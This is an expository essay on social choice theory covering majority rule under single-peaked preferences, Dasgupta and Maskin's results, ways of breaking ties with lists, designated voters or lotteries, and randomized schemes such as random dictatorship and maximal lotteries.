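In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that when the number of voters is odd and rankings are single-peaked, the median favourite is the Condorcet winner. The median voter and everyone with a higher favourite form a majority that prefers it to any lower budget, and the same argument applies to higher budgets. Majority preferences are also transitive, so choosing the Condorcet winner satisfies alpha, gamma and independence as well as the four original conditions. This is true even with three or nine voters, for whom no rule satisfies the four conditions for three alternatives if all rankings are possible. The median rule treats all alternatives alike because it makes the same choices as majority rule,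 although it may look biased towards moderate budgets.

It is also strategy-proof. A voter who wants c is already above the median, so exaggerating has no effect, and pretending to want a could only lower the result. Under plurality, by contrast, the two voters with the ranking cba could make b win instead of a by pretending to rank b first.

With an even number of voters, there may be two middle favourites. Hervé Moulin resolves this by adding a "phantom" voter whose ballot is fixed in advance. If two voters want a and two want b, a phantom ballot for b makes b win. This restores decisiveness and preserves anonymity, but the phantom's ballot favours some alternatives over others.

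Some issues have no single natural order. When voters choose both the size of a budget and how to spend it, for example, majority preferences may still form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from List and others that deliberation sometimes makes preferences closer to single-peaked, even when people still disagree about what is best.

### Where majority rule works

Single-peaked preferences are only one way to avoid cycles. Dasgupta and Maskin say that a rule "works well" on a set of rankings if it satisfies weak Pareto, anonymity, neutrality, alpha and generic decisiveness whenever all voters' rankings belong to that set. Their definition of a rule also requires independence. Majority rule works well on a set exactly when no three rankings in it form a Condorcet cycle over any three alternatives.

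If the set contains such a cycle, no rule works well. Dasgupta and Maskin prove this by dividing a large electorate into n equal groups. One group has the ranking xyz, another yzx, and the rest zxy. Suppose that a group loses when it disagrees with all the others about a pair. Then F cannot choose x from the three, because only one group prefers x to z, and it cannot choose y, because only one group prefers y to x. So it chooses z, and by alpha z also beats y, although two groups prefer y. Two groups therefore lose to the rest. Giving more groups the ranking yzx shows in the same way that three groups lose, then four, and eventually that n − 1 groups lose to one, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that a lone group wins leads to a similar contradiction.

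Majority rule therefore works well wherever any other rule does. Leaving aside exceptional cases such as exact ties, if another rule chooses differently from majority rule in a profile where majority rule works well, then there is a set of rankings on which majority rule works well and the other rule does not.

Plurality, for example, works well only if every set of three alternatives includes one that no voter ranks first. The three budgets fail this condition because each is some voter's favourite. Borda's rule works well only if, for any three alternatives, all voters agree on which is best, which is worst or which is in the middle.

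The theorem depends on all five conditions. If we drop any one of them, some other rule does at least as well as majority rule.

| Condition dropped | Rule that does at least as well |
|---|---|
| Weak Pareto | Minority rule, which reverses every majority |
| Anonymity | Dictatorship |
| Neutrality | A fixed order of precedence that only a unanimous vote can override |
| Alpha | Plurality or Borda's rule |
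| Generic decisiveness | Two-thirds majority and similar rules |

Alpha is the most controversial of the five. Supporters of Borda's rule reject it because they think voters' opinions of a third alternative can be relevant to the choice between two others. Dasgupta and Maskin's argument gives them no reason to switch to majority rule unless they object to spoilers.

Dasgupta and Maskin (2020) add strategy-proofness, for coalitions as well as individual voters. Majority rule satisfies it on every set of rankings without a Condorcet cycle, and no other rule satisfies all the conditions on any set. Majority rule resists manipulation because, if a coalition prefers y to the Condorcet winner x, its members' true rankings already count for y against x, and lying cannot add to that support.

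This result assumes that voters can submit only rankings from the permitted set, even when they lie. In the seven-voter budget election, b is the Condorcet winner. If one of the voters with the ranking cba submits cab, which is not single-peaked, a beats b by four votes to three, b still beats c, and c still beats a. Dasgupta and Maskin's random choice from the Smith set could then produce any of the three budgets. They assume that the chance of getting a, the voter's least favourite, is enough to deter the lie. But a voter who thinks c is far better than b, and b only slightly better than a, would have good reason to take the risk.

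## Breaking the ties that remain: lists, privileged voters and lotteries

If voters may rank the alternatives in any order, three voters can submit the ballots abc, bca and cab, and any anonymous and neutral rule must then return all three alternatives. If the voters are filling one post, they need a further step to choose one of them.

### Three ways to break one tie

The group could agree in advance on a list, such as a, b, c, and choose whichever tied alternative comes first on it. It could also choose the tied alternative that a designated voter ranks highest, or draw lots. Suppose voters 1, 2 and 3 submit the rankings abc, bca and cab respectively.

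| Method | Original ballots | Voters 1 and 2 exchange ballots | a becomes b, b becomes c, c becomes a |
|---|---|---|---|
| List a, b, c | a | a | a |
| Voter 1's ranking | a | b | b |
| Equal lottery | 1/3 each | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |

Using voter 1's ranking violates anonymity, which requires the second result to be the same as the first. The list violates neutrality, which requires the winner to change from a to b in the last column. The lottery satisfies both conditions, but it is not a function from profiles to alternatives, because a second draw with the same ballots can produce a different winner.

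Two familiar ways to break a tie between two options are to keep the status quo and to give the chair a casting vote. The list generalises the first, and the designated voter generalises the second. The list helps whoever supports a, while the other method always helps the designated voter. Arribillaga and colleagues show that under fallback bargaining, voters never regret an honest ballot if a designated voter breaks the ties, whatever the numbers of voters and alternatives. If a list breaks them, this holds only for some of these numbers.

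### Confining the damage

A fixed list often favors some alternatives more than necessary. Suppose three voters use plurality and break ties with the list a, b, c. Their first choices all differ in 48 of the 216 possible profiles, and a wins all 48. Overall, a wins in 104 profiles, while b and c win in 56 each.

Only 12 of the 48 ties are Condorcet cycles. In each of the other 36, exactly one alternative is the second choice of two voters, so it has the highest Borda total. Choosing it is compatible with anonymity and neutrality. If the group breaks ties by Borda's rule first and uses the list only for the 12 cycles, a wins in 80 profiles, and b and c win in 68 each.

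Xia generalises this idea. A refinement of a rule picks one member from each of the rule's choice sets. A profile is problematic if every refinement violates anonymity or neutrality there, and a refinement is "most equitable" if it violates them only at problematic profiles. Such a refinement is at least as likely as any other to satisfy both conditions, whatever the probabilities of the profiles. Xia proves that every anonymous and neutral rule has a most equitable refinement.

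An alternative is fixed if every symmetry of the profile leaves it in place, and a profile is problematic if none of the tied alternatives is fixed. For example, when the ballots are abc and bac, plurality returns a and b, but only c is fixed, so the profile is problematic.

#### Xia's tie-breaking method

Finding a most equitable refinement requires choosing consistently across all profiles that differ only in the names of voters and alternatives. Xia's method does this with a priority order for names, here a, b, c, which also puts the rankings in alphabetical order.

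1. Find the renaming of the alternatives that produces the most ballots abc. If several do, choose among them by the number of ballots acb, then bac, and so on.
2. Among the tied alternatives that are fixed, choose the one whose new name comes first.
3. If there are none, use a list, a designated voter or a lottery.

Suppose the ballots are abc, bac and cab, so that plurality returns a three-way tie. Three renamings turn one of the ballots into abc.

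| Renaming | Resulting ballots |
|---|---|
| None | abc, bac, cab |
| Swap a and b | abc, bac, cba |
| c becomes a, a becomes b, b becomes c | abc, bca, cba |

Only the first two rows contain the ballot bac, and of those only the first contains cab, so the names stay as they are and a wins. If the same preferences had been submitted under other names, as bca, cba and abc, the method would have renamed the alternatives to restore the ballots in the first row, and b would have won. The order of priority therefore favours no particular alternative.

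Twenty alternatives can be renamed in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, but the method requires checking only the renamings that turn one of the most common ballots into the ranking with the highest priority. There are no more of these than there are voters, so a computer can find the winner quickly.

Xia's method is impartial but has few other merits. When all alternatives are tied and fixed and one ranking is more common than any other, it chooses the alternative at the top of that ranking. A group would do better to break ties first with another rule it has reason to trust, such as Borda's, and use Xia's method only for ties that remain.

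#### New York's ballots

Xia's impossibility result for New York's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary holds because voters did not have to rank all 13 candidates. Suppose a million voters each name one candidate, and seven candidates get 100,000 votes each while the other six get 50,000 each. Rotating the names within each group moves every candidate but leaves the tally unchanged, so no anonymous and neutral rule can pick a single winner. The same construction works for any electorate of 30 or more, since every whole number from 30 up is a sum of sixes and sevens.

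Nothing like this happened in the actual count. A most equitable rule would have needed an arbitrary choice only if it had.

### The part of a tie-break that the ballots determine

Feys asks how much of a tie-break comes from the data and how much from elsewhere. He puts two tied alternatives in the same group if some symmetry of the ballots and the provisional standings takes one to the other. In the Condorcet cycle, with all three alternatives tied, a, b and c form one group. An alternative that is alone in its group passes Xia's test.

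Feys proves that there is only one way to group the alternatives so that two are in the same group exactly when a symmetry connects them. This follows almost immediately from how he defines his groups. His other theorem, which is more informative, shows that any strict ranking that refines the standings and keeps each group together is built by ordering the groups that are tied with each other and ordering the alternatives within each group. He regards both kinds of order as arbitrary.

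His own example shows that this goes too far. Two of eight voters submit each of the ballots abcd, bacd, abdc and badc, and all four alternatives tie in the provisional standings. Swapping a and b, or c and d, leaves the ballots unchanged, so the groups are {a, b} and {c, d}. Eight of the 24 rankings keep these groups together, and Feys considers none of the eight better justified than the others. But every voter prefers both a and b to both c and d, so weak Pareto gives a good reason to rank {a, b} above {c, d}. Doing so favours no voter or alternative by name, and only the order within each group then has to be arbitrary.

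To settle that order, a group must treat some alternatives unequally, use chance, or use information that the ballots do not contain, such as the candidates' ages. Such information can be a reason for a choice if it is relevant to the decision. If age is irrelevant, a rule that always prefers the older candidate is just a fixed list of the candidates in order of age.

### Winning equally often

Ozkes and Sanver propose consequential neutrality, which requires a decisive rule to choose every alternative in the same number of profiles. Every neutral decisive rule meets this condition, but so do some rules that are not neutral.

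With six voters, no rule can be anonymous, neutral and decisive, however many alternatives there are. When there are five alternatives, the only ties iterated plurality returns are two-way and three-way, and because the rule is neutral, ties of the same size occur equally often. There are ten possible three-way ties, so each alternative can be made the winner of two of them.

| Winner | Three-way ties | Two-way ties |
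|---|---|---|
| a | abc, abd | ab, ac |
| b | bcd, bce | bc, bd |
| c | cde, acd | cd, ce |
| d | ade, bde | de, ad |
| e | abe, ace | ae, be |

The resulting rule is decisive, anonymous and consequentially neutral, and satisfies weak Pareto. The construction works if the number of alternatives m does not divide the number of voters n, and m divides the number of possible k-way ties for every k up to m that divides n. Both conditions hold whenever m is a prime that does not divide n. Ozkes and Sanver also find suitable rules whenever there are two or three voters and at least four alternatives.

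With three voters and three alternatives, however, even consequential neutrality is incompatible with the other three conditions. It would require each alternative to win in 72 of the 216 profiles. Under anonymity, profiles that differ only by an exchange of ballots have the same winner. These profiles come in sets of three or six, except for the six profiles in which all three voters submit the same ranking. Under unanimity, each alternative wins in two of those six, so its total number of wins must be two more than a multiple of three, which 72 is not. Ozkes and Sanver make a similar argument for two voters and two alternatives.

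Ozkes and Sanver prove that anonymity, consequential neutrality and decisiveness are always compatible when there are more alternatives than voters, but only without any guarantee of following unanimous preferences. With two voters and two alternatives, six of the 16 decisive rules are consequentially neutral, although Ozkes and Sanver's formula counts each of them twice. Four of the six are neutral but not anonymous. The other two are anonymous, but one of them chooses x whenever the voters agree, even if they agree on y, and chooses y whenever they disagree. The other does the reverse.

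Alternatives that win in equally many profiles have equal chances of winning only if all profiles are equally likely. If everyone on the six-member committee expects a tie between a, b and c, the table favors a, and a's equal share of the other, less likely ties does not offset this advantage.

### Equal treatment within groups

Many committees already distinguish between their members or their options. Bubboloni and Gori divide the voters into subcommittees and the alternatives into classes. They require anonymity only when voters exchange ballots within a subcommittee, and neutrality only when alternatives are renamed within a class.

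Let g be the greatest common divisor of the subcommittee sizes. A decisive rule can satisfy weak Pareto and both partial conditions exactly when g has no prime divisor less than or equal to the size of the largest class. In that case, any rule that satisfies the partial conditions but returns ties can be made decisive while still satisfying those conditions.

If a committee has a president, the subcommittees are the president alone and everyone else. Then g is 1, and a decisive rule exists for any number of alternatives. In the three-voter cycle, with voter 3 as president, the rule could choose c, which the president ranks first, or b, which the president ranks last. The partial conditions allow the president's role to differ from the others' but do not require it to be more powerful.

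The method does not always need a privileged individual. Twelve people could form subcommittees of five and seven, and g would again be 1. Alternatively, a group can keep full anonymity and divide the alternatives into classes. With nine voters and four candidates, no rule satisfies all four conditions and weak Pareto. But if two candidates are internal and two external, and the rule may treat these classes differently, a suitable rule exists because the largest class has two members and nine is odd. This departs less from neutrality than a complete list of the four candidates would, but the committee still has to justify treating internal and external candidates differently.

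### Lotteries as collective decisions

A rule can use chance for more than breaking ties by assigning a probability to each alternative in every profile. Economists call such a rule a social decision scheme, and the first three conditions have natural versions for it.

- Anonymity: exchanging ballots leaves every probability unchanged.
- Neutrality: renaming the alternatives renames the probabilities in the same way.
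- Ex post efficiency: a dominated alternative has probability zero.

When lotteries are allowed, symmetry helps determine the result. In the Condorcet cycle, anonymity and neutrality require a probability of 1/3 for each alternative. With the ballots abc and bac, the same two conditions require equal probabilities for a and b, and ex post efficiency excludes c, so a and b get 1/2 each.

#### Random dictatorship

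Under uniform random dictatorship, the group draws one ballot, with each ballot equally likely, and chooses the alternative ranked first on it. The probability that an alternative is chosen is therefore the share of voters who rank it first. No voter has a reason to lie, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and an honest ballot then ensures that the group chooses the voter's favourite.

Gibbard proved in 1977 that when there are at least three alternatives and voters may submit any strict ranking, every strategy-proof and ex post efficient scheme draws a dictator with fixed probabilities. Strategy-proof here means that no false ballot ever increases a voter's expected utility, whatever utilities fit the voter's true ranking. Hermida-Rivera notes in *Self-Equivalent Voting Rules* (2025) that adding anonymity makes the probabilities equal. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic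 rule that meets Gibbard's conditions has one permanent dictator. A lottery that meets them avoids this only by choosing a temporary dictator at random.

More rules are strategy-proof if ex post efficiency is not required. *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (2017) gives two examples. Randomised Borda chooses each alternative with probability proportional to its Borda points. Randomised Copeland draws two alternatives at random and holds a majority vote between them. Both are strategy-proof but not ex post efficient, since each chooses b one time in three when everyone submits abc.

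Random dictatorship also ignores compromises. Suppose the ballots are abc and cba, and each voter values a first choice at 10, b at 9 and a last choice at 0. The draw gives each voter 5 on average, while b would give each of them 9. Börgers and Smith (2014) prove in *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules* that other voting rules can improve on random dictatorship for everyone, if they allow a voter's best ballot to depend on what they expect others to do. In this example, a rule might offer the two voters b in place of the draw if both accept it.

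#### Maximal lotteries

Maximal lotteries use majority margins instead of first places. Suppose one alternative is drawn from lottery p and another from lottery q, and the voters then choose between the two. Lottery p is maximal if, for every q, the alternative drawn from p gets at least as many votes on average as the one drawn from q. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty.

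In the earlier cycle with ballots abc, bca and cab in shares of 35, 33 and 32 per cent, a beats b by 34 points, b beats c by 36 and c beats a by 30. The maximal lottery gives each alternative a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so a gets 36 per cent, b gets 30 and c gets 34. The lottery's average margin against b, for example, is 0.36 × 34 − 0.34 × 36 = 0.

The four schemes give very different results in the original seven-voter election, with three ballots abc, two bca and two cba.

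| Scheme | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random dictatorship | 3/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 |
| Randomised Borda | 2/7 | 3/7 | 2/7 |
| Randomised Copeland | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Maximal lottery | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The maximal lottery seems the most sensible here, since it selects b, the Condorcet winner, with certainty. But it is not strategy-proof in Gibbard's sense. If one voter with the ranking cba submits cab, the margins become 1 for a over b, 3 for b over c and 1 for c over a. The probabilities change to 3/5 for a and 1/5 each for b and c. If that voter values c at 10, b at 1 and a at 0, their expected value rises from 1 to 2.2.

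#### When voters may be indifferent

That voter would lose by lying if b were almost as good as c. A weaker condition could therefore count a false ballot as manipulation only if it helps the voter under every set of utilities that fits the true ranking. *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2016) combines this condition with a stronger form of efficiency. A lottery is inefficient in this sense if another lottery is at least as good for everyone and better for someone under every set of utilities that fits the rankings.

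No anonymous and neutral scheme satisfies both conditions when there are at least four voters and four alternatives and voters may be indifferent. If all rankings are strict, uniform random dictatorship satisfies both. The difficulty is how to choose among the drawn voter's favourites when there are several.

An obvious solution is random serial dictatorship, which puts the voters in random order. The first voter keeps only their favourites, the second keeps their own favourites among those, and so on. Brandl and colleagues test it on the following preferences.

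| Voter | Best | Next | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and c | – | b and d |
| 2 | b and d | – | a and c |
| 3 | a and d | b | c |
| 4 | b and c | a | d |

Random serial dictatorship gives a and b probabilities of 7/24 each, and c and d 5/24 each. A coin toss between a and b would be just as good for voters 1 and 2, who would still get a favourite half the time. Voters 3 and 4 would also get a favourite half the time, and would never get their worst alternative. So every voter should either prefer the coin toss or be indifferent.

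To prove that every other scheme fails too, Brandl and colleagues reduced the problem to four voters and four alternatives and wrote the conditions as logical and arithmetical constraints. A solver found that just 94 of these constraints, covering 47 profiles, could not all hold together. The proof-checking program Isabelle/HOL confirmed the resulting proof.

A group therefore has to choose which condition to give up. Random serial dictatorship violates only efficiency, and maximal lotteries violate only strategy-proofness. Maximal lotteries seem preferable for a committee whose members know little about one another's preferences. Members will rarely know which lie would help them, whereas an inefficient lottery can hurt them even if everyone votes honestly.

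#### Voting on the voting rule

Hermida-Rivera defends random dictatorship on different grounds. Suppose a group votes under its current rule on whether to replace it, and members judge each candidate rule by what it would choose from their present ballots. If a fourth voter with the ballot bca joins the Condorcet cycle, plurality chooses b. Two of the four voters prefer a to b, so they would rather have a rule that chooses a. A plurality vote between the two rules is then tied, and plurality may be replaced.

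Now suppose the group uses uniform random dictatorship to choose among the four individual dictatorships. If each voter ranks their own dictatorship first, each dictatorship gets a probability of 1/4, which reproduces the current rule. Hermida-Rivera calls a rule self-equivalent if it can reproduce itself this way for every profile and whatever other deterministic, neutral rules are available. He proves that uniform random dictatorship is the only self-equivalent rule that is anonymous, neutral, ex post efficient and monotonic. A rule is monotonic if an alternative's probability falls only if some voter moves another alternative above it.

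This is a weak kind of stability, because self-equivalence requires only that some way of resolving voters' indifference between rules reproduces the original rule. The second and fourth voters both have the ballot bca, so each is indifferent between their own dictatorship and the other's. If both ranked the second voter's dictatorship first, it would get a probability of 1/2 and the fourth voter's would get none. Hermida-Rivera concedes that no rule would be self-equivalent if every way of resolving indifference had to reproduce it. A group can also avoid the problem by using a different procedure to change its rules, as many constitutions do.

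### Equal chances and unequal results

Suppose ten voters split evenly between x and y, and a coin toss selects x. The supporters of y lose, but they cannot complain that anyone's vote counted for more than theirs. A list that put x first would have settled the tie against them before anyone voted. When the ballots give no reason to prefer either side, each side can claim at most an equal chance, so a lottery is the fairest way to break such a tie.

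Drawing the list by lot is fair only if the group draws a new one each time. A list drawn once and kept for twenty years gives every alternative the same chance at the start, but then favours the same alternative in every tie.

A lottery is harder to justify when one side has more votes. In the community of 61 Reds and 40 Blues, the Reds win every majority vote. Random dictatorship gives the Blues about 40 per cent of decisions and only about a 1 in 24,000 chance of losing twenty in a row, which is an advantage for a permanent minority. But on average only 52 per cent of people get the result they want on each issue, compared with 60 per cent under majority rule. If a decision will never recur, the Blues might win against the wishes of most people, and no later draws would compensate the Reds.

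Someone who cares about how people fare may object to a lottery even if the two sides are equal. Suppose Ann's welfare would be 10 under a, 0 under b and 4 under c, while Ben's would be 0, 10 and 4. A coin toss between a and b gives each an expected welfare of 5, so both prefer it to c. But the toss is certain to leave one of them with 0, whereas c would leave both with 4. Maximin favours the coin toss when applied to expected welfare and c when applied to final welfare.

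Ann and Ben would both choose the coin toss, so imposing c on them for the sake of equality is hard to defend when the stakes are modest. The objection to the coin toss is stronger if 0 means losing a home or a basic right, because having had a fair chance of avoiding the loss does not help the person who suffers it. In that case they do not need a lottery, since c is fixed and an anonymous and neutral rule can choose it.
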